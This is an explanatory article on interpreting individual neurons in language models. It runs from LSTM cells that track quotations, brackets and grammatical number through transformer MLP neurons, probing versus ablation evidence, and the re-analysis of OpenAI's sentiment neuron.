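# Interpreting single neurons in language models, from LSTM cells to automated explanations

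## What a neuron is and what it means to interpret one

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a character, a word or a piece of a word). Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers by which it multiplies and adds, so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. The weights stay fixed after training. Training includes no explicit rules about quotation marks or grammar, so if part of the network tracks them, it does so because that improved the predictions.

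While a model processes text, it holds long lists of numbers that change from token to token. A neuron (sometimes called a "unit" or "cell") is one entry in such a list. Since 2015, researchers have looked for neurons whose values track something a person can name, such as an open quotation or a plural subject. They found some, but many other neurons fit no single description. This led much of the field to study features learned by a second network (a sparse autoencoder or transcoder) instead of neurons. Work from 2025 and 2026 has reopened the question of whether that change was necessary. To follow the dispute, one needs to know which numbers count as neurons and what evidence it takes to say that one of them "represents" something.

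### The memory cell of an LSTM

A recurrent network reads text one token at a time and carries a summary of what it has read from each step to the next. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, carries two lists of numbers, a memory vector c and a hidden vector h. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, give the update at step t as

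c_t = f · c_(t−1) + i · g

h_t = o · tanh(c_t)

All the multiplications run entry by entry, so every memory cell has its own f, i, g and o. At each step, the network computes these four values from the layer's input and the previous hidden vector. Three of them are gates, which a sigmoid keeps between 0 and 1. The forget gate f sets what fraction of the old value stays in the cell. The input gate i sets how much of the candidate value g, a number between −1 and 1, enters the cell. The output gate o sets how much of the cell's content passes into h, the vector that the next layer and the final prediction use.

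Suppose an LSTM cell records whether the text is inside a quotation. At the opening mark, the input gate i and the candidate value g go close to 1, and so does the cell. Over the following characters, the forget gate f stays near 1 and i stays near 0, so the cell keeps its value. At the closing mark, f drops to 0 and clears the cell. Karpathy and colleagues remark that writing down weights that do this is a simple exercise. Nobody had shown, however, that training on real text produces them.

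How long a cell can hold a value depends on how close its forget gate f is to 1. After 100 steps, about 0.003 percent of the value is left if f is 0.9, and about 90 percent is left if f is 0.999. In the LSTMs trained by Karpathy and colleagues, several cells had forget gates that were almost always above 0.9, so they could carry information across long passages.

### The MLP neuron of a transformer

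The transformer, the design behind today's language models, has no memory that it updates token by token. It keeps a vector for each position in the text and passes all of these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from other positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which works on each position separately. Both blocks add their results to the position's vector:

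new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

This running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Every layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and writes to it by adding a vector. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into a score for each possible next token.

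The neurons sit inside the MLP block. In the plain version, and leaving aside constants and a rescaling step, neuron number i has the activation

a_i = σ(w_i · x)

Here x is the residual stream at one position, w_i is the neuron's input weights, and σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The product w_i · x is large when x points in roughly the same direction as w_i, so the input weights work as a template. A second matrix, the down-projection W_down, then converts the layer's activations into one vector the size of the stream. Each neuron has one column of that matrix, d_i, and the block outputs the sum a_1·d_1 + a_2·d_2 + … over all its neurons. Each neuron therefore adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by its activation. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

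Most recent models use a gated version, which Shazeer proposed for transformers in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). It takes two readings of the stream and multiplies them:

a_i = σ(W_gate x)_i · (W_up x)_i

The down-projection follows as before. In the SwiGLU variant, σ is the Swish function, z times the sigmoid of z. Swish is close to zero when z is strongly negative and close to z when z is strongly positive. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) traces SwiGLU through the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen model families.

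A ReLU neuron's activation is either zero or positive, but a gated neuron's can also be negative. If the gate reading is 4, the activation is about 12 when the other reading is 3, and about −12 when the other reading is −3. When the activation is negative, the neuron adds its output vector to the stream with the sign reversed. The texts that make the activation negative may have nothing in common with the texts that make it positive, so *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) treats each gated neuron as two features, one for each sign. Anyone who inspects only a gated neuron's highest activations can miss what it does when its activation is negative.

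### Why some coordinates are special

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the MLP activations, the values a_i, from the MLP output, the vector that the down-projection produces. Both are lists of numbers, but the architecture gives a reason to look for meaning in the individual entries only for the activations.

Suppose a stream has two coordinates and the vector (1, 0) represents a plural subject. Rotating the whole space by 45 degrees turns this vector into roughly (0.71, 0.71), spread evenly over both coordinates. If every matrix that writes to the stream includes this rotation, and every matrix that reads from it includes the opposite rotation, the two cancel and the model computes exactly what it did before. The first coordinate no longer means "plural", but the predictions are unchanged, so it was an accident that the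 original vector lay along a coordinate.

Rotating the coordinates and then rotating them back does change the result if there is a nonlinearity in between. Suppose two neurons have the values (1, −1) before ReLU. ReLU turns these into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) to roughly (1.41, 0), ReLU leaves it unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The results differ because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so its effect depends on the directions of the coordinates. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such a set of coordinates a privileged basis and reserves the word "neuron" for coordinates of this kind. MLP activations qualify, and so do the memory cells of an LSTM, since its gates multiply each cell separately. The MLP output does not, because it goes straight into the residual stream, where later layers apply matrices to it.

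In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) applied the rotation to a real model with 200 million parameters, after changing its rescaling step so that it too did not depend on the choice of coordinates. The model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, barely changed from about 3.02. This result supports the argument about architecture, but the argument does not predict the paper's other finding, that 20 to 60 of the stream's 1,280 coordinates took extreme values in a typical layer of the original model. With randomly chosen directions, those extremes would have been spread across many coordinates. They tentatively attributed the pattern to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales its adjustments separately for each weight and so gives the existing coordinates a special role.

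A later comparison of 12 language models supports the same conclusion. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) matched each residual-stream coordinate of one model with the most similar coordinate of another. The average correlation was 0.27, compared with 0.25 after a random rotation. This small gap appeared in every pair of models, and it grew during training in a separate test on models of five sizes. The best rotation they found aligned the models far better than the native coordinates did. The coordinates of the residual stream thus carry a little meaning of their own, which they acquire in training, whereas an MLP's design already favors its individual neurons.

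Even a privileged basis guarantees nothing about what a neuron responds to. Researchers have long disputed whether one unit stands for one thing. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, called a code local if it uses one computing element for each entity, and distributed if each entity involves many elements and each element serves many entities. Neuroscientists call the extreme local case a "grandmother cell", a neuron that responds only to one's grandmother. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, recounts that the name began as a joke in a 1969 lecture by Jerome Lettvin and that the idea faded from research without anyone having disproved it. In language models, researchers call a neuron monosemantic if it responds to one nameable thing and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Polysemantic neurons may occur because a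 model stores more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition.

### What "this neuron represents X" can mean

The statement that a neuron represents plural subjects can make three different claims, and each calls for its own evidence.

Calling a neuron a "plural-subject neuron" may mean that it is active when the subject is plural. To check this, researchers can collect the passages on which the neuron is most active and look at what they share, or run the model on sentences with and without plural subjects. They need to check for two kinds of error, since the neuron may be active only on plural subjects but inactive on most of them, or active on all of them but also on many other inputs.

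It may mean that someone could tell from the neuron's activation whether the subject is singular or plural. The usual tool for this is a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the activation. A probe can succeed even if the neuron is active for both kinds of subject. For example, if the activation is 5 for singular subjects and 3 for plural ones, a probe can still tell them apart.

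It may also mean that the neuron causes behavior that concerns plural subjects, so that changing its activation changes the verb form the model chooses. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) similarly distinguishes an observational test, which shows at most that a model encodes a concept, from an intervention test, which shows whether the model uses it.

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, found that the neurons from which a probe can read an attribute only partly overlap with those the model uses. They studied a multilingual version of BERT, covering nine languages and 13 grammatical attributes such as number and gender. Their "neurons" were the 768 coordinates of the vector that one layer passes to the next, which lack the privileged basis of MLP activations. They ranked these coordinates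 for each attribute by three methods. Two used probes, and the third chose the coordinates whose average value differed most between, say, singular and plural words. The third method did not excel at finding coordinates from which a probe could read the attribute. But when they altered the top-ranked coordinates and observed the model's predictions, they found that the model used the third method's top coordinates more than the top coordinates from the other two methods.

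They also found that a probe's accuracy can depend more on the probe than on the neurons. In some cases, one type of probe did better with a random or deliberately bad choice of neurons than another type did with its own best choice, partly because the first type memorized individual words.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions between what a probe could read and what affected the answer in image models that count objects. In middle layers, altering the positions belonging to the objects flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. In the last layer, a probe could read the count from those positions, but altering them no longer affected the answer. Evidence from probes therefore can't replace evidence from interventions, or the reverse.

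Philosophers use "represent" more strictly. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), an internal state represents something only if it carries information that the system can exploit and plays a role in the mechanism behind the behavior. For example, a realistic sculpture that represents a person in a gallery no longer represents anything while it is used as a paperweight. Much of the neuron literature uses the word more loosely, so readers have to check which of the three claims each experiment supports.

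### Ablation and steering

Researchers can test the causal claim by ablating the neuron. They run the model with the neuron's activation fixed at zero, or at its average over many texts, and compare the output with that of a normal run. If the neuron helps the model choose plural verbs, ablating it after "The parents" should shrink the gap between the scores for "are" and "is". Unrelated predictions should stay the same, because if everything got worse, the test would show only that the model had broken down. Zero is the simpler replacement, but some neurons are almost never at zero in ordinary text, and the unusual value alone may cause errors. Using the average partly avoids this problem.

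Steering sets a neuron's activation to a chosen value or multiplies it by a factor α. A factor of 1 changes nothing, 0 is the same as ablation to zero, 2 doubles the neuron's contribution, and a negative factor reverses it. Arora and colleagues steered one neuron in layer 23 of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 50 questions, such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. By varying α between 0 and 2, they could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of the questions. An automatic description of this neuron's activity mentions only the word "is" in sentences about state capitals. Someone who knew only the description would not have guessed the neuron's effect on the answer, or vice versa.

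Interventions can also mislead. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite experiments on attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention block. After researchers ablate a head, later parts of the model compensate for some of the loss, by an amount that varies with the input. A weak effect may therefore mean that the component does little, or that other components compensated for its loss. In zebra finches, briefly silencing one song region of the brain disrupts singing immediately, whereas birds recover from the deficit caused by permanent damage to the same region. The difference arises because sudden silencing also upsets downstream circuits. A strong effect therefore shows that a component matters to the behavior, but not what it computes. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to state beforehand what operation they think a component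 performs, and to derive from it which quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave unchanged.

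## Recurrent cells that track quotes, brackets and grammatical number

In 2015 Karpathy and colleagues showed that ordinary training produces cells like the hypothetical quotation cell described above. They trained LSTMs to predict the next character in Tolstoy's *War and Peace* (about 3.3 million characters, almost all plain English) and in the Linux kernel's source code (about 6.2 million characters, full of brackets, comments and indentation). The networks had one to three layers of 64 to 512 cells each.

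To see what a cell did, they colored each character of a passage according to the cell's value at that point. Some of the colorings were easy to read. One cell turned on inside quotations. In the kernel code, other cells turned on inside the parenthesis after an "if" or inside strings and comments, and another grew stronger as the code was indented more deeply. One cell started each line at a high value and declined character by character until the next line break. The lines of the novel break about every 70 characters, so a record of the distance from the last break helps to predict the next one. (In 2025 researchers found features that track the position in a line in a transformer too.)

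The quotation cell held its value across a passage of about 230 characters, which is surprising because Karpathy and colleagues traced each prediction error back through only 100 characters when adjusting the network's weights. Training therefore could not directly adjust the weights to preserve information about an opening quotation mark 230 characters earlier. They suggested that the cell first developed on shorter quotations and then generalized. This is plausible because keeping a value for one more character takes the same gate settings whether the quotation has lasted 20 characters or 200.

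Karpathy and colleagues found cells whose forget gates almost always stayed above 0.9, and described them as "nearly perfect integrators". They found no cells whose forget gates almost always stayed below 0.1, which would keep almost nothing from one step to the next. Gates in the first layer mostly took intermediate values, which they could not explain.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, an essay about the same kind of network, Karpathy (2015) estimated that about 5 percent of the cells were interpretable. The essay gives neither a criterion nor a count, so the figure is an impression. Its examples include a cell for web addresses and one that turned on inside the double square brackets of Wikipedia links, but only after the second bracket. Karpathy picked them because they looked interesting, and he called his conclusions "slightly hand-wavy" because the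 network's state is large and mostly distributed.

Karpathy and colleagues did not ablate any of their readable cells or report how often the quotation cell was wrong. They did show that the network as a whole used distant information, by comparing it with a model limited to the previous 20 characters. The LSTM did much better on line breaks, closing brackets and quotation marks. For the closing brace that ends a block of code, its advantage was small when the opening brace was at most 20 characters back, grew up to a distance of about 60 characters, and then slowly shrank. The LSTM must therefore have stored something about the opening brace, but the comparison doesn't show which cells stored it.

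### A quotation cell worked through by hand

The remark that such a cell is simple to write down can be checked. Suppose the text uses the same straight mark to open and close a quotation, as plain-text files usually do. The cell then has to treat one character in two opposite ways, and it can do so only because its gates also read the previous hidden vector. Let q be 1 if the current character is a quotation mark and 0 otherwise, and let h be the cell's own output at the previous step. The following weights work, with the output gate fixed at 1:

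f = sigmoid(4.6 − 9.2q)

i = sigmoid(−4.6 + 9.2q − 12.4h)

g = tanh(2.65q)

On the string a"no"b, starting from an empty cell, they give these values:

| Character | Forget gate f | Input gate i | Candidate g | Cell c | Output h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| " | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| n | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| o | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
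| " | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| b | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

At both the opening and closing quotation marks, the forget gate erases the cell's old content and the candidate value is close to 1, so only the input gate differs. Before the opening mark, h is 0, so the input gate opens and the cell fills. Before the closing mark, h is 0.74, and the negative weight on h keeps the input gate shut, leaving the cell empty.

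This cell would fail on a quotation of 230 characters because its value would fade too far by the end. The input gate would then open at the closing mark, as if a new quotation were starting, and from then on the cell would be on outside quotations and off inside them. A forget gate of 0.999 instead of 0.99 would prevent this.

### Cells that count

A quotation cell needs only two values, but a cell that tracks nested brackets has to count how deep they go. On the string ((a)b), the depth runs 1, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, pointed out that an LSTM cell can count with its gates at their limits. Setting f and i to 1 and g to +1 or −1 raises or lowers the cell's value by one. Setting f to 1 and i to 0 makes the cell ignore a character, and setting both to 0 resets its value to zero.

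The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM, can't do this. Its new state is a weighted average of the old state and a candidate between −1 and 1, so it stays within that range. With numbers of limited precision, the range can hold only a limited number of distinct counts. Researchers had often treated the two designs as near equivalents.

Weiss and colleagues then tested whether networks learn the counting solution through training. They trained an LSTM and a GRU, each with ten cells, to recognize strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, with up to 100 of each. The LSTM stayed accurate up to 256 of each letter. The GRU accepted strings with one b too many once there were more than 38 a's, even though it had trained on longer strings. On 1,000 test strings, the LSTM scored 100 percent and the GRU 87 percent. In plots of the LSTM's cells,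 one dimension rose through the a's and fell through the b's, while the GRU's values were much harder to interpret.

The LSTM's count eventually drifted because the gates never quite reached their limits. If a cell adds 0.99 for every a but subtracts only 0.98 for every b, it is off by one after 100 pairs. Beyond 256 pairs, the trained network rejected correct strings and accepted strings with one extra b.

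A trained network may also spread a count over several cells. *LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) is a tool for finding such groups. The user marks a stretch of text and sets a threshold. The tool selects the cells that stay above the threshold throughout the stretch, then searches the dataset for other stretches where the same cells do so. Strobelt and colleagues tried it on an LSTM trained on an artificial language of parentheses nested up to four deep. When they marked the start of a fourth-level stretch, the tool selected several cells, and the matching stretches seemed to be at the fourth level too. Because the depth never exceeds four, a network can track it with cells for particular levels and doesn't need an unbounded counter.

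On ordinary text, Strobelt and colleagues rarely found single cells with a clear meaning, except for those that tracked quotes, brackets and commas. In a model trained on newspaper text, the set of active cells differed between noun phrases and verb phrases, though they did not trace the difference to any one cell. Single cells were easier to read in a model trained on the chords of rock and pop songs, where a cell might turn on at the start of a familiar progression and off when it resolved. This suggests that the early examples were easy to read partly because quotes and brackets, unlike most of language, are rigid patterns with explicit marks at both ends. Strobelt and colleagues also noted that their tool can suggest a hypothesis but can't confirm it.

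### Two units for grammatical number

Grammatical number is harder to track than quotation marks because no single character marks where it begins and ends. In "the boys near the car greet the guy", the verb must agree with "boys", not the nearer noun "car". In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) investigated which parts of a network carry the subject's number across the words before the verb. The best-known interpretable unit at the time, found in 2017, tracked the sentiment of product reviews. As far as Lakretz and colleagues knew, nobody had yet systematically worked out how individual cells handle a linguistic phenomenon.

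Lakretz and colleagues used an LSTM that Gulordava and colleagues had trained to predict the next word of Wikipedia articles. It had two layers of 650 units, 1,300 in all, and no special training in subject-verb agreement. Lakretz's team filled fixed sentence patterns with words from small pools, generating 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns. For each sentence, they compared the probabilities the network gave to the singular and plural forms of the verb, and counted the answer as correct if the right form was more probable. Guessing would score 50 percent.

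They then set each of the 1,300 units to zero, one at a time, and repeated the tests. Only zeroing unit 776 or unit 988 consistently brought the network close to chance on the hard sentences, in which the subject and the noun between it and the verb differ in number.

| Example | Intact network (% correct) | Ablated unit | After ablation (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 776 | 48.0 |
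| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | 988 | 54.2 |
| The boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2 | 776 | 63.7 |
| The boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2 | 988 | 54.0 |
| The boys near Pat greet | 68.9 | 776 | 39.9 |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 776 | 78.3 |
| The boys openly and deliberately greet | 99.3 | 776 | 79.2 |
| The boy openly and deliberately greets | 98.7 | 988 | 82 |

Ablating unit 776 substantially reduced accuracy only when the subject was plural, and ablating unit 988 only when it was singular. Neither ablation reduced accuracy by as much as 10 percent on simple sentences such as "the boy greets the guy", or on sentences with one or two adverbs before the verb. The damage from each ablation was therefore specific to one grammatical number and to sentences with more distance or complexity between subject and verb.

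On a test set of natural sentences, ablating the plural unit lowered accuracy from 93.9 to 75.3 percent, while ablating the singular unit, 988, had no comparable effect. Testing on these sentences alone would have missed unit 988. Natural sentences mix easy and hard cases, so averaging over them can hide the effect of a unit that matters in one kind of hard case.

### How the two units store a number

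The gates of the two units explain the effects of the ablations. Lakretz and colleagues worked out how an ideal cell would have to behave, then compared the real gates with that. When unit 988 processes "the boy near the cars greets", its forget gate closes at "boy" and clears the cell's old contents, while its input gate opens and lets in a negative value. Through "near the cars", the input gate is shut and the forget gate is close to 1, so the plural noun can't overwrite the stored singular. The output gate opens just before the verb. Unit 776 does the same for plural subjects.

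Both units store grammatical number as a negative value. Whether that value raises or lowers the score of a possible next word depends on the sign of the weight from the unit to that word, and the weights from unit 988 to singular verbs are negative. If the unit's output is −0.8 and its weight to "greets" is −0.5, it adds 0.4 to the score of "greets". If its weight to "greet" is 0.5, it subtracts 0.4 from that verb's score. For each of the two units, the weights to singular and plural verbs form two separate groups, while two arbitrarily chosen units show no such separation.

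The real gates differed from the ideal only in that the input gate was still slightly open at the word right after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculated that this helps with compound nouns, in which the second noun carries the number.

The gates must receive a signal that marks when the subject has appeared and when the verb is due. To find this signal, Lakretz and colleagues trained a probe to predict from the units' activity how many grammatical phrases were still open at each word. They chose sentences in which a word's position did not predict this number. The probe accounted for 85 percent of the variation, and a small subset of units contributed most. Unit 1150 stood out among them. Its activity rose from the subject to the main verb and then fell abruptly, even when other verbs came in between.

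Unit 1150's outgoing weights are consistent with it controlling the number units, 776 and 988. Compared with the connections from other units, its connections to their forget gates were exceptionally positive and its connections to their input gates exceptionally negative. While unit 1150 is active, it therefore pushes the forget gates toward 1 and the input gates toward 0, which helps the number units keep the number they have stored. When its activity turns negative after the verb, it pushes the gates the other way, and the number units can store the number of a new subject.

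The evidence for unit 1150 is weaker than for the number units. When Lakretz and colleagues ablated each unit individually, removing unit 1150 did not consistently reduce accuracy to chance. Ablating the syntax units as a group lowered accuracy on sentences with an intervening noun more than ablating random groups of the same size, though in one of five conditions the difference was only marginally significant. Unit 1150 may well control the number units, but the evidence for this consists of its activity, its weights and a test that removed other units as well.

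### What the rest of the network does

Ablating units 776 and 988 did not ruin the simple sentences, which suggested that other units also carried number. To test this, Lakretz and colleagues trained a probe to read the subject's number from the activity of all the other units when the subject appeared, then applied it at later words. It worked for several words, up to the "the" before the second noun. At the second noun, it began to give the wrong answer almost every time, because the activity had switched to the new noun's number.

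The network thus has a second, distributed code that holds the number of the latest noun, wherever it appears in the sentence. Lakretz and colleagues identified ten units that behave this way. Ablating all ten lowered accuracy on the simple sentences more than ablating random groups of ten did. This code also helps explain the scores in the table. With unit 776 ablated, it still favors a plural verb when the last noun is "cars", and accuracy stays at 78.3 percent. When the last noun is "Pat", it favors a singular verb, and accuracy drops below chance.

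They also noticed that the two number units almost always held the right number even when the network chose the wrong verb. They suspected interference from the distributed code but left the question open.

A probe trained only on the subject word would not have singled out units 776 and 988 from the ten others. It took the ablations and the tests at later words to show that the two groups have different functions.

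### Nested clauses, Italian readers and French gender

Lakretz and colleagues repeated their main findings in networks with other random starting weights, which suggests the findings were not specific to one network. A follow-up by Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, studied 20 Italian LSTMs that differed only in their starting weights, but no single ablation reduced a network's accuracy to chance. In the network they examined most closely, ablating the most important unit, number 815, lowered accuracy on plural subjects followed by a singular noun from 94 to 75 percent.

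They then ablated the most important units together. For plural subjects, ablating two units brought the average network to chance, and every network reached chance with fewer than four. Removing more units lowered accuracy to about 10 percent, so the networks chose the singular almost every time. The singular seems to be the default, with a few units dedicated to overriding it. In 19 of the 20 networks, the most important unit had the same pattern of gates as in English. But in seven of these, one unit stored both singular and plural, one as a positive value and the other as a negative one. Separate singular and plural units are therefore only one of the solutions that training can produce.

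Such a small mechanism should have a small capacity. In "the son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids…", the network has to store the number of "son" until the verb "avoids" and, in the meantime, the number of "girl" until the verb "loves". If the number unit is already storing the number of "son", nothing is left to carry the number of "girl" past "fathers". This led to the prediction that the network would get the number of the inner verb wrong, even though that verb is closer to its subject than the outer verb is.

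The network did fail there, scoring below chance on the inner verb when the two subjects differed in number, because it usually gave that verb the number of the outer subject. It did much better on the outer verb. When the inner subject was right next to its verb, as in "the son that the girl loves avoids…", accuracy on the inner verb was clearly above chance, as expected if the short-distance code took over. The network made almost no errors when one clause ended before the other began.

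Lakretz and colleagues then gave the same kinds of sentences to 61 Italian students, who read them word by word and pressed a key when they noticed a mistake. Like the network, the students missed more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one. But they stayed just above chance on the sentences the network failed on. A difference in number between the two subjects also hurt the network's performance more when the inner clause was longer, while the students showed no significant effect of this kind. The account based on single units therefore correctly predicted where the network would fail, but only partly predicted human errors. Lakretz and colleagues considered the possibility that people can track two such dependencies at once and would fail at three, but they had not tested this.

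Grammatical gender is another test, because a reader usually can't infer it from a noun's meaning. In French, *la robe* (the dress) is feminine and *le sac* (the bag) is masculine, and adjectives must agree with the noun. The Italian networks also had units for gender, and ablating three of those units brought accuracy close to chance. Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2022) found that French LSTMs also predict gender agreement reliably over long distances. In *Sparse Encoding of Grammatical Gender in LSTM Language Models* (2025), they ablated every unit of eight French networks, one at a time, on sentences with up to 11 words between the noun and the word that agrees with it.

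They found between one and five critical units in each network. In some constructions, removing one of these lowered accuracy by more than 40 percent. In the network they describe in detail, unit 1098 mattered for gender in general, unit 870 for the gender of plural nouns, and unit 958 appeared to track sentence structure, much like unit 1150 in the English model. The same units mattered for agreement with both adjectives and past participles.

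Ablating the gender units damaged feminine agreement much more than masculine. Sukumaran and colleagues interpret the masculine as a default encoded diffusely across the weights, as the singular seems to be in Italian. However, the Italian study tested for a default gender and found none. It is unclear whether the difference comes from the languages, the test sentences or the networks.

It is also unclear how much these findings depend on the LSTM architecture. Lakretz and colleagues suggested that gating makes an LSTM more likely to store simple features in single units, because each gate acts directly on one cell and affects the others only indirectly. A transformer has no such cells and can use attention to retrieve information about the subject. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) studied seven large language models and ablated much larger groups of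 units, the top 1 percent for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. The resulting effects could come from a few decisive units but don't establish that such units exist.

### Why the number units are better evidence

The largest networks Karpathy and colleagues studied had 1,536 cells, and someone who looks through that many for anything recognizable will probably find something. Without a record of how many cells the researchers inspected, or of how often the chosen ones were wrong, a reader can't tell from a colored passage whether a quotation cell is dependable, even though the passage looks more convincing than a column of accuracies. Lakretz and colleagues chose their test before they looked at any unit's activity, applied it to all 1,300 units, and then interpreted the two that stood out.

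The ablations also showed that the network uses units 776 and 988, whereas the colored passages can't show whether the network uses the quotation cell. The account of how the two units work was also specific enough to test, because it implied that the network would fail on one verb of a nested sentence and succeed on the other. The researchers could check this on sentences they hadn't used to find the units.

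The corresponding experiment on quotation cells would have been easy to run in 2015. Karpathy and colleagues had already measured how well the network predicted a closing brace at different distances from the opening one. They could have done the same for closing quotation marks, first with the quotation cell on and then with it fixed at zero, and checked that the prediction of ordinary letters stayed the same. If the network had still closed its quotations after 200 characters, that would have shown that another cell held the same information.

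## The sentiment neuron and the difference between readable and necessary

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) found the sentiment unit two years before the number units were discovered, and by a different method. Their paper, *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, describes the unit in a language model they had trained on 82 million Amazon product reviews. A 2019 re-analysis showed that a classifier does about as well without that unit. The two results are compatible because sentiment can be readable from a unit that the classifier doesn't need.

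### How a classifier exposed one unit

The model was a multiplicative LSTM, a variant whose recurrent weights depend on the current character. It had one layer of 4,096 units and was trained only to predict the next byte of text, which in English is usually the next character. Training took about a month and used no sentiment labels.

To find out what the model had learned, Radford and colleagues ran it over a text, recorded the final values of all 4,096 memory cells, and squeezed them into the range from −1 to 1. They then trained a logistic regression, a classifier that adds up weighted inputs, to tell positive texts from negative ones. The classifier got 91.8 percent right on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of sentences from movie reviews. The previous best was 90.2 percent, from an ensemble of 30 models. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017),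 232 labeled examples were enough to match the ensemble's result, while the ensemble had needed 6,920.

A classifier with 4,096 inputs normally needs far more examples than this one had. But this one was trained with an L1 penalty, which adds the sum of the weights' absolute values to the error that training minimizes, so the weights of unhelpful inputs go to zero. Radford and colleagues noticed that the classifier used surprisingly few units, and one stood out when they compared the units' contributions.

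Radford and colleagues at OpenAI tested this unit on full-length movie reviews from IMDB. The distribution of its values at the end of each review had two peaks, one for negative reviews and one for positive ones, and a simple threshold classified 92.30 percent of the reviews correctly. A classifier using all 4,096 units reached 92.88 percent. The researchers concluded that the unit holds almost everything the model retains about sentiment.

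Colored passages, like those Karpathy and colleagues had made, showed how the unit's value changed as the model processed the text. The value changed sharply at words such as "best" and "horrendous". In "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film", it fell after "lost" and fell further at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" expresses no sentiment. The unit therefore does more than respond to emotional words. Radford and colleagues tentatively suggested that it exists because knowing a review's sentiment helps to predict the next characters, and because an LSTM's gates may favor storing such a feature in one cell.

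### Writing reviews with the unit held fixed

Radford and colleagues also had the model write reviews while they held the unit at +1 or −1 at every step. At +1, the model produced lines such as "Best hammock ever!", while one review at −1 included the phrase "A waste of time and money." The control was imperfect, as one negative sample opens with "Great little item" before complaints about fitting it to a crib.

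They printed random samples but did not count how often the tone matched the setting. Adelani, Mai and colleagues (2019) measured this with their own version of the network in *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models*. They gave it 1,000 real reviews each from Amazon and Yelp as starting texts, generated 20 new reviews from each review, and used a separate classifier to check whether the new reviews kept the original's sentiment. On Amazon, 63.2 percent did when the network ran normally, and 70.7 percent did when they fixed the sentiment neuron at the matching value. On Yelp, the figures were 71.0 and 70.1 percent, a difference within the margin of error.

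These numbers somewhat understate the unit's influence, because the starting text already pushes the network toward the right tone and the comparison measures only what the unit adds. Still, about three reviews in ten came out with the wrong sentiment when the unit was fixed, so OpenAI's description of it as "a direct dial" is too strong for this network.

### Deleting the unit from the classifier

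Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, took the weights that Radford and colleagues had released and trained new classifiers on the recorded cell values. One classifier received all the units, one received all but the sentiment neuron, and one received the sentiment neuron alone. They used four collections of reviews, with the following accuracies in percent:

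| Dataset | All units | Sentiment neuron deleted | Sentiment neuron alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 91.76 | 91.87 | 88.52 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (short) | 87.52 | 86.96 | 84.52 |
| Amazon customer reviews | 91.38 | 90.72 | 88.33 |
| IMDB (long) | 92.28 | 91.77 | 91.46 |

Deleting the neuron never lowered accuracy by more than 0.66 points, and on the Treebank it raised accuracy by 0.11 points. That rise, on a single split of the data, is weak support for Donnelly and Roegiest's inference that the neuron can hinder a classifier. The last column is more informative, showing that the neuron alone falls about three points short on the three sets of short texts and less than one point short on IMDB. Radford and colleagues based their claim about a single number on IMDB, the dataset most favorable to it.

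Donnelly and Roegiest then drew 100 units at random, trained a classifier on them, and repeated this 1,000 times on the Treebank. Most of these classifiers beat the sentiment neuron, whose score fell in the lower tail. A random draw of 100 units from 4,096 includes the sentiment neuron only about 2 percent of the time, so the classifiers must have relied on sentiment information in other units. A few other units even rivaled the sentiment neuron when used alone.

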